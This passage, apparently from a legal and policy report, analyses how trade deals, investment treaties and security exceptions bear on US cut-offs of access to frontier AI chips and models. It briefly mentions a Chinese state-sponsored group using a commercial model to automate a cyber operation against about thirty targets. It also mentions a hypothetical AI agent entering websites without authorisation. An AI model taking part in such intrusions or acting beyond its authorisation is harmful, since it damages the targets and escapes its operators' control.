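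### The deals of 2025 and 2026

The United States has meanwhile made its own bilateral deals, and several mention AI or the chips it runs on. Most began as negotiations over the tariffs that President Trump imposed in 2025.

| Deal | What Washington offered | What the partner offered | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia and Cambodia, October 2025 | Tariffs of 19 per cent, with exemptions | Alignment with US export controls | Drafted as binding, without an independent tribunal |
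| EU framework, August 2025 | A 15 per cent ceiling on most tariffs; efforts to ease chip exports | Purchases of US chips; security rules in line with American ones | Political statement |
| Technology deals with the UK, Japan and South Korea, autumn 2025 | Cooperation on research and AI exports | The same | Not binding |
| Saudi and Emirati chip approvals, November 2025 | Export authorisations | Security conditions; investment from the UAE | Authorisations under US law |
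| Pax Silica, from December 2025 | Cooperation on supply chains | The same | Political declaration |

The agreements on reciprocal trade that Malaysia and Cambodia made with the United States go furthest. Both countries committed to align with US unilateral export controls and to stop their companies from supplying what the United States withholds. The United States accepted no limit on its controls. Malaysia also promised not to ban or set quotas on exports of rare earths and other critical minerals to the United States. It was the weaker party that gave something close to a supply guarantee, which is a promise to interrupt supply only on stated grounds and by a stated procedure.

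These promises would complicate a treaty against coercion. If the United States cut off a third country to make it change its policy, Malaysia might have to help enforce the cut-off under its promises and refuse to help under the treaty.

Malaysia faced new US controls despite aligning itself with Washington. In July 2025 it began to require permits for exports and transshipments of American AI chips, and in October it signed the reciprocal agreement. Thirteen months later the Commerce Department put it on the list of five countries that need licences for advanced chips. Singapore, an early signatory of Pax Silica, is on the same list. Washington can argue that chips were still reaching unauthorised users through these countries, but neither partner had obtained a commitment that it could invoke against the new rule.

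The EU's framework has the same imbalance in milder form. The EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones. Washington said it would try to facilitate the exports once those requirements were in place. The EU's promise is also weak, because it cannot order private companies to buy chips. But the sequence favours Washington, which can wait to see the European rules before acting.

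The technology deals with Britain, Japan and South Korea are more evenly balanced, mostly because they require little of anyone. They list areas for joint work, such as AI research, standards and exports. Such deals also give little protection. Washington suspended the British one in December 2025, three months after signing it, because it wanted concessions in other trade talks.

According to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), the US Commerce Department authorised one Saudi and one Emirati company to receive the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. The UAE accepted conditions that included removing Huawei equipment, and committed about $1.4 trillion to American energy and AI projects over ten years. The paper comes from a Chinese university and is hostile to American policy, but it relies largely on American press reports for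 these details. The authorisations cover particular shipments, and Washington can decide whether to allow later ones.

In early 2026 American officials considered applying the Gulf model worldwide. Fudan University describes a draft rule with tiers based on purchase size. Orders of up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips would have had a conditional exemption, and larger clusters would have needed prior American approval. A buyer of more than 200,000 chips would have needed security assurances from its government and matching investment in American AI. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, said the worldwide scope raised concerns that the American government wanted "negotiation leverage with allies". A White House official told Axios the draft did not reflect the president's views, and the government withdrew it on 13 March.

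Three days later the Commerce Department invited proposals for the American AI Exports Program, which a presidential order had established in July 2025. Under the programme, groups of American companies offer foreign buyers a "full-stack" package of chips, data storage, models, security and applications. Some groups must be able to supply every layer at any time, while others form for a single deal. The Secretary of Commerce selects the groups in consultation with other departments. Washington promises to promote the packages, but sellers still need any export licences the law requires. Buying a package is simpler, but it makes the buyer dependent on American suppliers at several layers at once, so switching later would cost more. Under the hold-up argument, Washington could use this dependence to demand larger concessions, and the programme includes no promise that it will not.

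Pax Silica requires less of its partners. It gives them a forum for joint projects and for reducing their dependence on China, but no enforceable right to American models or chips. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reported that the EU and several European governments joined in June while Washington was still restricting their access to frontier models. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments were deciding to join, use American technology where they could, and otherwise build alternatives.

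On export controls, these deals mainly bind the partners, who accept American controls or meet American conditions, while the United States remains free to change both. Partners do benefit from tariff relief in return, and those that fear Chinese pressure may want common controls anyway. But a lower tariff on Malaysian goods does not help a Malaysian data centre that cannot get chips.

### After the Supreme Court's tariff ruling

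On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most of the 2025 tariffs, does not authorise tariffs. The ruling gave every country relief from those tariffs, including countries that had made no concessions to get them lowered.

The ruling did not cancel the partners' commitments. A commitment to align with export controls does not depend on the tariff statute, although a partner could now argue that the bargain had lost its basis. Malaysia was well placed because it had not yet brought its agreement into force. The EU had more reason to keep its framework, since the 15 per cent ceiling also covers semiconductor tariffs imposed under a separate national security law that the ruling did not affect.

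Washington could also renew the tariff threat under other laws. The president first imposed a tariff under a law that limits it to 150 days unless Congress extends it. The government has since used Section 301 again, as Brazil's complaint at the WTO shows. A partner that abandoned its deal after the ruling would have risked a new tariff under one of these laws, with no promised ceiling on the rate.

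This is a warning for anyone who would offer trade concessions in return for American restraint on AI, or the reverse. One side's promise may depend on a legal power that a court later removes, while the other side remains bound. Drafters could avoid the problem by exchanging like for like, for example American chips for Malaysian minerals, and letting each side suspend supply if the other does.

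### Access for "trusted partners"

The June directive led other rich countries to ask for an arrangement covering the models themselves. Leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) met in Evian, France, from 15 June, three days after the directive. The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* cites diplomats who said several delegations discussed a "trusted partners" scheme at the opening dinner, mainly with Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies. If Germany were a partner, its government could seek access for any German hospital. If the partners were individual companies, Washington could admit one German bank and refuse another, and the German government would have no standing to object.

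President Macron argued that wider access was in Washington's own interest, saying that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment (Japan Today, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). The leaders' statement of 17 June was much less specific. They asked officials to study how frontier models might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, while talks on the access scheme continued (The Straits Times, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*).

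Washington lifted the restrictions on 30 June, which removed the immediate reason for a scheme. Axios reported that Anthropic and the administration were continuing with Project Glasswing, which Anthropic had earlier planned to extend to 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. The allies got back roughly what they had wanted, but only with permission that the Commerce Department could withdraw. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that partners should help set common standards "rather than having something that gets imposed".

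By September the discussion among ministers had moved to safety testing. BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reports that Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, spoke to G7 counterparts on 22 September about a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release. Such a board might help with access, because a government that trusted a shared evaluation would have less reason to impose a sudden ban, but it would not oblige anyone to supply a model that had passed.

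The G7's digital ministers, including the American representative, met online on 20 October. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, a detailed account by the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), reports that the chair's statement called for a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents. The statement also listed a dedicated high-level group as a future option, but the ministers had still not decided on it four months after Evian. The account mentions no access scheme.

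In early July the EU had a delegation in the United States to settle the scope, level and frequency of a separate technology dialogue, which Axios expected to cover frontier models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". A treaty against coercion would protect that kind of choice, but Regnier was stating the EU's own position, which Washington had not agreed to respect. The EU also had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as an alternative while it waited for Mythos.

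### Washington and Beijing

The clearest case of mutual restraint on export controls is the truce of autumn 2025, when Washington and Beijing each suspended a new set of controls. China secured American restraint where Malaysia and the EU did not, very probably because it could withhold something that American industry needs. The truce is fragile because each side kept its rules ready for use. In 2026 the two governments extended it to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

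In September, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to hold an AI dialogue, which the American side calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* describes a plan for talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with a round in November, and a channel for reporting incidents. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments also expected to exchange best practices for testing models before release and keeping them under human judgment, as Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports. None of these plans concerns access to chips or models.

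Even an incident channel would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents, the consultant Paul Triolo explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He suggests a likely trigger would be an AI agent entering websites or other internet resources in either country without authorisation. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

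Events in November supported his view. On November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department announced its rule on remote access to chips. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and that neither Trump's opening remarks nor the Chinese account of the meeting mentioned chips. Trump told Fox News that week that the United States might sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

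At the summit, Xi called for more coordination on AI safety, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026). The Chinese side reported a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* (The Straits Times) found no major breakthrough. The same day, Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026). China wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, its foreign ministry spokesman said in *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* (Yeni Şafak).

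## Investment treaties and claims by private investors

Only governments can bring cases at the WTO, so a company that loses access to chips or a model has to persuade its own government to act. Investment treaties let a foreign investor sue a government directly before an international tribunal, a procedure called investor-state arbitration. More than 2,000 of these treaties are in force, most of them between two countries.

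Most investment treaties contain the same core promises. The host government must give foreign investors "fair and equitable treatment", which protects them against arbitrary decisions, broken assurances and unfair procedure. It must pay compensation if it expropriates an investment, even indirectly, such as when an investor keeps its shares but loses control of the company. It must also let investors move their money out of the country. Wolters Kluwer's *A Crash Foretold?* reports that a tribunal in a case against Pakistan extended this right to detained ships, because the treaty counted movable property as an investment. An investor might argue the same for servers or model weights, although the transfer clauses in American treaties mostly list kinds of payment.

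An investor begins by notifying the government and waiting through a cooling-off period, which lasts six months under the treaty between China and the Netherlands. A tribunal, usually of three arbitrators, then decides whether it may hear the case, whether the government broke the treaty and how much the government owes. Members of ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre, must treat the financial part of an ICSID award like a final judgment of their own courts. Courts in more than 170 countries enforce other foreign awards under the New York Convention of 1958, unless they find one of the few defects it lists. If the government still refuses to pay, the investor can try to seize the government's commercial property abroad.

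US investment treaties generally forbid the tribunal to suspend the disputed measure during the case, and a government that loses may pay damages instead of changing its policy. The June 2026 directive lasted 18 days, about a tenth of a six-month cooling-off period before an investor can file a claim.

### Who could sue the United States

The United States has agreed to investor-state arbitration with several dozen countries, including South Korea, Singapore and Poland. It has no such treaty with Japan, Britain, Germany, France, the Netherlands, Taiwan, India or China, and the USMCA ended this kind of arbitration for Canada. A Canadian pipeline company, TC Energy, claimed more than $15 billion after President Biden revoked the permit for its Keystone XL pipeline in 2021. A tribunal dismissed the claim in 2024 because NAFTA, the USMCA's predecessor, had ended before Biden revoked the permit.

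A foreign fund that owns shares in an American AI laboratory has the best chance of getting a tribunal to hear its claim, because treaties list shares as investments and rarely require a minimum stake. Anthropic's investors include the Qatar Investment Authority, the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan and GIC, a Singaporean state fund. All three would lose money if the US government stopped Anthropic from selling abroad, but only GIC comes from a country whose treaty with the United States would let it sue.

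GIC would probably recover little for a measure like the June directive. A claim of expropriation would almost certainly fail, because the directive took away neither GIC's shares nor their long-term value. A claim of unfair treatment would have better prospects, since the government gave Anthropic so little notice or explanation. But the American agreement with Singapore ties fair treatment to the minimum standard in customary law, and many tribunals have held that only serious misconduct breaches that standard. Any damages would also cover only GIC's share of the business lost in less than three weeks.

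The owner of a data centre outside the United States usually cannot use an investment treaty to challenge US export controls, because the treaty covers only investments in the United States. Suppose a South Korean company owns a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, and the United States refuses an export licence for its chips. South Korea's agreement with the United States protects Korean investments on American soil, so it does not cover the data centre. A NAFTA tribunal applied this rule in 2008 to Canadian cattle farmers who lost their American market when the United States closed the border over mad cow disease. It dismissed their claim because their herds and feedlots were all in Canada. The Korean company could bring a claim over a data centre in Texas, but chips used there would not need an export licence.

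Malaysia has promised to align with American export controls. If Malaysian officials honoured that promise by withholding a permit from a Chinese-owned data centre in Johor, the owner might instead have a claim against Malaysia under its investment agreements with China, and Malaysia could have to pay damages for enforcing an American policy.

An ordinary customer has the weakest position. Korea has a suitable treaty, but a Korean bank that pays a monthly fee to use an American model has no investment in the United States. Tribunals usually look for a contribution of capital or other resources, a certain duration and a share in the risk of an enterprise, and they do not count an ordinary purchase. Many American treaties also expressly exclude claims for money that arise only from cross-border sales. The bank may have spent a great deal on adapting its software to the model, which makes it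 vulnerable to hold-up, but it spent that money in Seoul, so the spending does not count as an investment in the United States.

China has investment treaties with Japan, South Korea and most of Europe, so it is more exposed to such claims than the United States. These treaties protect investments made in China, and could cover a Japanese-owned magnet factory there that cannot get an export licence, but not a carmaker in Nagoya that only buys the magnets.

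### The cancelled Indian satellites

The closest precedents come from India, where the government cited security when it ended a contract for scarce technology. In January 2005 Antrix, the commercial arm of the Indian space agency, agreed to lease capacity on two satellites to Devas Multimedia, a Bengaluru start-up that planned to offer broadband. The German company Deutsche Telekom invested $99.2 million through a Singapore subsidiary and acquired 20.73 per cent of Devas, according to The Indian Express' *US court upholds $101m Deutsche Telekom award over failed Devas-Antrix satellite deal*. Other investors held their shares through companies in Mauritius. In February 2011 a cabinet committee decided to annul the contract because the government wanted the spectrum for its own needs, including military ones.

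The Mauritian companies sued India in *CC/Devas v. India*. In 2016 a majority of the tribunal attributed 60 per cent of the spectrum to India's essential security interests and held India liable for expropriating the other 40 per cent. IISD's *PCA tribunal holds India liable for unlawful expropriation and FET breach* (2018) reports that the investors also won their fair-treatment claim, because India had not told them about the committee's decision. They lost their discrimination claim because there was no evidence that India had targeted foreigners.

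Deutsche Telekom sued separately under India's treaty with Germany. In December 2017 the tribunal unanimously found that India had treated the company unfairly, and criticised both India's reasons for its decision and its lack of openness in making it. A government that cuts off access suddenly and explains little may therefore have to pay compensation even if it has real security concerns, although the outcome also depends on the wording of the treaty's security exception.

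Collecting the money has been slow. Deutsche Telekom won about $101 million in May 2020, and India then failed to overturn or block the award in Switzerland, Germany and Singapore. A federal judge in Washington confirmed it on 30 September 2026, more than 15 years after India cancelled the contract. By then the sum had grown to $132 million (Foretek, 2026, *India Must Pay $132M Deutsche Telekom Award, Judge Says*). *UK Court of Appeal rejects Devas investors’ plea* (Thyagarajan, 2026) reports that the court in London refused to enforce the Mauritian investors' award of more than €195 million because India had sovereign immunity.

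Devas, the customer itself, sued Antrix for breach of contract and won much more than its shareholders did. In 2015 a commercial tribunal awarded it $562.5 million plus interest. Indian courts later found that Devas had obtained the contract by fraud, and they annulled the award. The Dutch Supreme Court nonetheless left permission to enforce the award in place in March 2026, according to Mondaq's *Devas v. Antrix*. An American appeals court upheld confirmation of the award in August, but told the lower court to consider the Indian annulment. Devas's lawyers put the claim with interest at more than $2 billion, according to Mishra's *US court upholds Devas award enforcement against Antrix; claim tops $2 bn*.

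An AI customer could not easily bring a claim like Devas's. Antrix belonged to the state that cancelled the contract, whereas Anthropic is a private company and would answer that it had only obeyed the law. The shareholders' cases are a better guide, because the shareholders owned part of a local company that depended on the technology. A Korean software company would be in much the same position as Deutsche Telekom if it set up an American subsidiary to sell products built on Fable 5 and the US government then cut off the subsidiary's access.

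### Nexperia and Dutch emergency powers

The main recent dispute over chips is between a Chinese investor, Wingtech, and the Dutch government. Since 2019 Wingtech has owned Nexperia, which makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used an emergency law from 1952 to gain the power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions, citing a risk that technology and production would move to China. China then banned exports of Nexperia chips packaged in China, which caused shortages at European carmakers. Meanwhile, some of Nexperia's managers went to a court in Amsterdam, which suspended Wingtech's founder as a director of Nexperia and put nearly all the voting rights in Wingtech's Nexperia shares under independent administration.

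The minister suspended his order in November 2025 but did not revoke it. Orrick's *China’s Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026) notes that the suspension followed talks among China, the United States and the Netherlands. Wingtech reportedly filed a notice under the investment treaty anyway, and in May 2026 it was preparing a claim for more than $8 billion.

The Wolters Kluwer analysis, written soon after the suspension, calls an expropriation claim doubtful because the minister had not yet used his power to block a particular decision. It calls a claim of unfair treatment more plausible, since the Dutch government used a law meant for war or similar emergencies to deal with a commercial threat. The treaty has no security exception, so the Netherlands would have to plead necessity under customary law and show that it faced a grave and imminent peril and had no other way to protect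 itself. This would be difficult because the ministry had described the order as a precaution.

Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference* reports another obstacle to Wingtech's claim. The lawyer Onno Hennis thinks the Netherlands could blame the company's losses on the Amsterdam court, which acted within days of the minister. Blaming the court would not by itself defeat the claim, because international law treats a country's courts as part of the state. But to win a claim about a court's decision, Wingtech would normally have to show a serious failure of justice, which is harder than showing that a minister misused a law.

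By November 2026 Wingtech was fighting mainly in national courts. Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) reports that the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw claims it had filed in China and threatened it with penalties of up to €300 million. The Chinese business site Huxiu reports that the court-appointed administrators may look for outside investors, but that Wingtech needs their written permission to do the same. A forced sale would greatly strengthen a claim of expropriation, but the administrators said on 12 November that they had not decided to reduce Wingtech's stake.

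Huxiu also points out that China and the Netherlands have no treaty on enforcing each other's civil judgments. Both are parties to the New York Convention, so an arbitration award could be easier to enforce than a judgment from either country's courts.

The Dutch intervention came a day after Washington extended its export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, including Wingtech's. Wolters Kluwer suggests that American pressure may explain the timing. If so, the Netherlands faces the claim because of a policy that Washington wanted. Malaysia might end up in the same position over its chip permits.

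### Iran and the friendship treaties

Before the United States began to sign modern investment treaties, it made treaties of friendship and commerce with many countries. Private investors cannot sue under them, but governments can go to the International Court of Justice. Iran did so in July 2018, after President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement on Iran's nuclear programme and began to restore sanctions. Iran argued that the sanctions breached the Treaty of Amity the two countries had signed in 1955, when they were allies.

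On 3 October 2018 the Court unanimously ordered the United States to remove obstacles to exports of food, medicines, and the parts and services needed for safe civil aviation. This was an interim order, which a court issues to prevent irreparable harm before it decides a case. Iran obtained the order in 11 weeks, much faster than Deutsche Telekom obtained its money, and the order concerned access to goods rather than compensation. The United States announced the same day that it would end the treaty, and said its existing humanitarian exemptions were sufficient. The Court's orders are binding, but the Court cannot enforce them.

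Withdrawing from the treaty took the United States a year and did not end Iran's case, because, as The Algemeiner's *US to Challenge World Court’s Jurisdiction in Iran Sanctions Case* explains, the withdrawal was not retroactive. In February 2021, two and a half years after Iran sued, the International Court of Justice rejected the American objections and allowed the case to proceed. It had not yet decided whether the sanctions were lawful.

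An older Iranian case under the same treaty did produce a final ruling on liability. Iran sued in 2016 over American laws that let victims of terrorism collect damages from Iranian assets. In March 2023 the Court held that the United States had violated the rights of Iranian companies and owed compensation, but that the Court lacked jurisdiction over the claim concerning Iran's central bank, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *ICJ Rejects Iran's Bid to Release Assets Frozen by US*. Because the treaty was no longer in force after the American withdrawal, the Court declined to order the United States to change its conduct, though the country remained liable for past breaches.

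Similar treaties with Japan, Germany and the Netherlands remain in force and partly make up for the lack of investment treaties. The treaty with Japan provides for "freedom of commerce and navigation", as Iran's did. In a 1996 judgment on Iran's treaty, the Court interpreted "commerce" to include commercial activities in general, so Japan could argue that the word covers access to a model, whether or not the model's answers are goods. The United States could end this treaty too, on a year's notice, or invoke its security exception.

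### Writing an access contract as an investment

A customer could try to gain an investor's rights by putting capital into the supplier's country. A Korean company might pay for servers in Virginia in return for a tenth of their capacity over ten years and a share of the revenue from the rest. Such a contract would involve capital, duration and risk, and American treaties commonly list revenue-sharing contracts as investments. The company would be safer still if it set up an American subsidiary to own the servers and hold the contract, because its shares in the subsidiary would count as an investment even if the contract did not.

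The Deutsche Telekom judgment of September 2026 supports this design. India argued that the German company made only "preinvestment" preparations, because the satellite service never started. The judge replied that an equity interest remains an investment "if the host state later withholds an operational license". On this reasoning, the Korean company would keep its standing even if an export licence were refused.

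But a tribunal decides for itself whether a contract is an investment, whatever the parties call it. It might also compensate the company only for its loss on the servers in Virginia, not for the damage to its business in Korea. The arrangement could make hold-up worse, because the company would place more of its money under American control. Few hospitals or small software companies could afford it, and a Japanese company would gain nothing from it without an investment treaty between Japan and the United States.

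A new treaty could solve most of these problems by counting access contracts above a certain duration and value as investments, wherever the customer uses the model. The supplier state would then face claims from many more companies. The United States has been reducing its exposure to such claims, for example by dropping investor-state arbitration with Canada, so this would be among the harder clauses to get it to accept.

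### Whether damages deter

When an official cuts off a country's access, taxpayers pay the damages, often after that official has left office. In the earlier worked example, a supplier that exploits a dependent partner gains 50 at the partner's expense. Suppose investors with the right to sue bear a tenth of that loss and win half their cases. The supplier can then expect to pay 2.5, far too little to stop it. Even full compensation for every victim would not deter a government that valued a political concession more than its victims' losses.

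Damages are a greater burden for smaller states. An $8 billion award would be a serious expense for the Netherlands but a minor one for the United States, which has far more power to coerce others. Investor-state arbitration may therefore restrain middle powers more than the dominant states that a treaty on frontier AI would be meant to limit.

Still, arbitration forces a government to defend its decision with evidence, which the US government never had to do in public over the June directive. India lost partly because it did not keep investors informed, a mistake officials can easily avoid. The prospect of a claim could persuade a government to give notice and reasons, even if it would not stop one determined to cut off access.

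## The national security exception, and how the venues compare

Most treaties that could apply to frontier AI contain a security exception, a clause that lets a state depart from its obligations in order to protect its essential security interests. Governments cite security to justify almost all their restrictions on AI, so this clause would decide most disputes. The June 2026 directive cited technologies "essential to the national security of the United States", according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. A country that challenged American chip licences at the WTO could probably show a breach of GATT Article XI easily. The United States would then invoke Article XXI, and the case would depend on who decides whether that article applies. An exception is self-judging if the state invoking it makes that decision.

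### Article XXI(b), phrase by phrase

Article XXI(b) of the GATT allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The words "which it considers" let the member decide, at least in part, what is necessary. The GATT's general exceptions, which cover matters such as health and public morals, use "necessary" without those words, so a panel decides what was necessary.

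The action must also fall under one of three headings:

- It relates to fissionable materials, which has no bearing on AI.
- It relates to the arms trade, or to trade in other goods "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment".
- It is "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

The United States could use the military heading to defend a ban on chips for a Chinese weapons laboratory. A ban on chips for a commercial cloud company with the army among its many customers would be harder to defend, because the chips would be mainly for civilian use. The leading rulings concern emergencies, so the reach of the military heading is largely untested.

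The GATS has a similar clause, which would apply to remote use of a model. Its military heading covers services that provision a military establishment. The clause also requires members to inform the WTO's services council "to the fullest extent possible" when they use the exception for security or UN action, and when they stop. Article XXI has no such requirement.

### What the panel decided about Russia

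For decades no panel ruled on what Article XXI means. When Nicaragua challenged the 1985 American embargo under the GATT, the United States accepted a panel only on condition that it not examine the security justification. *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) identifies *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019) as the first case in which a panel interpreted the article.

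After relations between Russia and Ukraine collapsed in 2014, Russia stopped Ukrainian goods from crossing their shared border on the way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Trucks and trains had to detour through Belarus, and some goods could not cross at all. Russia did not try to show that these restrictions complied with the GATT. It argued that once it had invoked Article XXI, the panel could not examine them any further.

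The WTO panel conceded that the grammar allowed Russia's reading. "Which it considers" could apply only to whether an action was necessary, or also to which interests were essential, or even to whether one of the three headings applied. The panel rejected the widest reading because the headings exist to limit a member's discretion, and they would be pointless if a member could decide for itself that one applied. The 1947 negotiating history supported this conclusion. The panel held that invoking the article is not "an incantation that shields a challenged measure from all scrutiny".

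The panel therefore decided for itself whether there was an emergency. It defined one as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political or economic differences are not enough unless they also raise concerns about defence or public order. The American officials who proposed the clause had in mind the years 1939 to 1941, when the United States was not yet at war but was already taking security measures. The situation between Russia and Ukraine clearly met the panel's definition.

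The panel left the other questions mostly to Russia. A member may define its own essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith and explain them, more fully when the emergency is less like a war. The measure must also be a plausible way to protect those interests, but beyond that the member alone decides whether it is necessary. The European Union had wanted panels to consider whether less harmful alternatives were available. Russia explained itself partly through a "hypothetical question" about unrest in a neighbouring country, and the panel found this barely sufficient.

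This test is lenient towards mixed motives. Ukraine argued that Russia was punishing it for choosing a trade agreement with the EU. The panel agreed that the restrictions were a direct response to that agreement but called this only part of the explanation, since Ukraine's choice was connected to the wider conflict. Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen, in *Separating the Political from the Economic*, find that the restrictions had obvious economic motives and question whether they were plausible security measures. Under the panel's approach, an American chip control that protects both national security and Nvidia's competitors could pass the test.

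A government can still fail the test. In 2020 another panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar was an emergency, but found no connection between that emergency and the Saudi refusal to prosecute a company pirating Qatari broadcasts.

### The steel rulings and the American position

The United States lost four cases under Article XXI in December 2022. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey had challenged the tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium that it imposed in 2018, citing national security. Johnson, in *WTO Panel Finds Against US Section 232 Tariffs, USTR Slams Findings*, writes that the United States argued that the world's excess steel capacity was an emergency in international relations. The panel disagreed, defining an emergency as involving tensions "of a critical or serious nature" in their effect on international relations, as quoted by JD Supra.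 Third World Network reports that all four rulings reached the same result.

In the Chinese case, the panel considered statements from an OECD meeting and a G7 summit that called excess capacity a serious concern (WTO, 2022). It observed that both covered many economic subjects and called for cooperation. By the same reasoning, the G7's statements about the risks of frontier AI would do little to prove an emergency.

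The United States has never accepted that panels may make such decisions. The United States (2018) told WTO members that a panel could find only that the country had invoked Article XXI. According to the USTR summary, its lawyers argued in the Norwegian case that the words about war and emergency describe the "action" a member takes, so the member judges them along with everything else about the action. This reading is grammatically possible, but it makes the three headings little more than advice to the member.

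After the rulings, the United States said it had held its position for more than 70 years, according to AFP's *US rejects WTO verdict on its steel tariffs* (2022). It appealed to the Appellate Body, which could not hear the case. A law-firm alert, *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232*, reports that the United States also planned to seek an authoritative interpretation of Article XXI, which three-quarters of WTO members would have to approve.

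Under the panels' reading, American controls on advanced chips for China have a reasonable defence, because the two countries could plausibly go to war over Taiwan and the chips have military uses. The defence is weaker for the H200, because Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell it there in return for a charge. The 2019 panel's main example of bad faith was a member relabelling its trade interests as security interests. China has a similar problem, since SIPRI notes that China has suddenly imposed controls on critical minerals, and sometimes quickly withdrawn them, without a clear technical justification. But a panel that let the member decide what was necessary would give little weight to other states' complaint that the controls are disproportionate.

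### Treaties without a list

Newer treaties are even more favourable to the state that invokes the exception. Article 32.2 of the USMCA, Article 29.2 of the CPTPP and Article 18 of the 2012 US model investment treaty all let a state apply measures "that it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. They omit the GATT's three headings, so the state does not have to show that there was an emergency.

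A tribunal might still ask whether the member acted in good faith. The International Court of Justice took this approach in its 2008 ruling on Djibouti's complaint that France had refused to hand over a judicial file. The treaty let France refuse if it considered that helping would harm its essential interests, and the Court found that France's reasons fell within that clause. But the Court also held that France had breached a separate duty to give reasons for refusing, which shows that a self-judging exception does not have to cover every obligation in a treaty.

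In its trade agreement with South Korea, the United States ruled out even a review of whether a government invoked the security exception in good faith. Under a footnote, if a government invokes the exception in arbitration, the tribunal "shall find that the exception applies".

The 1991 investment treaty between the United States and Argentina permits measures "necessary" for public order or essential security interests, but it omits the words "it considers". During its financial crisis of 2001–02, Argentina froze utility prices and ended the peso's link to the dollar, and American investors sued. The tribunals held that they could decide whether the measures were necessary, but they reached different conclusions about the same crisis. In *CMS*, *Enron* and *Sempra* they rejected Argentina's defence. In *LG&E* the tribunal excused about 17 months of Argentina's conduct, and in *Continental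 Casualty* the tribunal accepted most of the defence. Review committees later annulled the *Sempra* award and much of the *Enron* award because of how the tribunals had handled Argentina's defence. Governments therefore have a legitimate reason to distrust full review, apart from wanting to act as they choose.

### The June directive under each wording

If a treaty required the United States to consult other members before cutting off their citizens' access to an AI model, the outcome of a British complaint about the June directive would depend on the treaty's security clause.

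| Wording | What the tribunal decides | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "Necessary" (US–Argentina) | Whether there was a threat and whether the measure was needed | Britain wins |
| "Considers necessary", with headings (GATT) | Whether a heading applied and whether the security link was plausible | Uncertain |
| "Considers necessary", without headings (USMCA, CPTPP) | At most, whether the United States acted in good faith | The United States wins |
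| The same, with the Korean footnote | Nothing | The United States wins |

Under the Argentine wording, Britain would rely on evidence that the directive achieved little. Anthropic said on the day of the directive that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same capability. The United States would need technical evidence to the contrary and has published none.

Under the GATT wording, the tribunal would ask whether there was an emergency, not whether the directive was needed. A flaw in a software product does not obviously qualify. The United States could point to tension with China and to a case from late 2025 in which, by Anthropic's own account, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercial model to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. Britain would reply that cutting off British researchers did nothing about Chinese hackers. The United States could answer that it had no time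 to separate safe users from dangerous ones, and the plausibility test is easy to pass. It would have more difficulty proving that there was an emergency.

Under the USMCA wording, Britain would have to show that the United States did not believe its own security claim. Anthropic and the government both describe a dispute about a security flaw, so Britain would almost certainly fail.

### Five ways to draft the clause

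A treaty on AI could limit its national security exception to a closed list of dangers, such as help with biological weapons, serious cyberattacks and military use by a named adversary. A tribunal could then check whether a cut-off matched the list, but the list would soon be out of date. The GATT's drafters gave nuclear materials their own heading in 1947 and could not have anticipated AI. Secrecy is another obstacle. RUSI notes that the US executive order of June 2026 uses a classified threshold to decide which models the government may preview. If a treaty used such a threshold, nobody outside the US government could check whether a model had crossed it.

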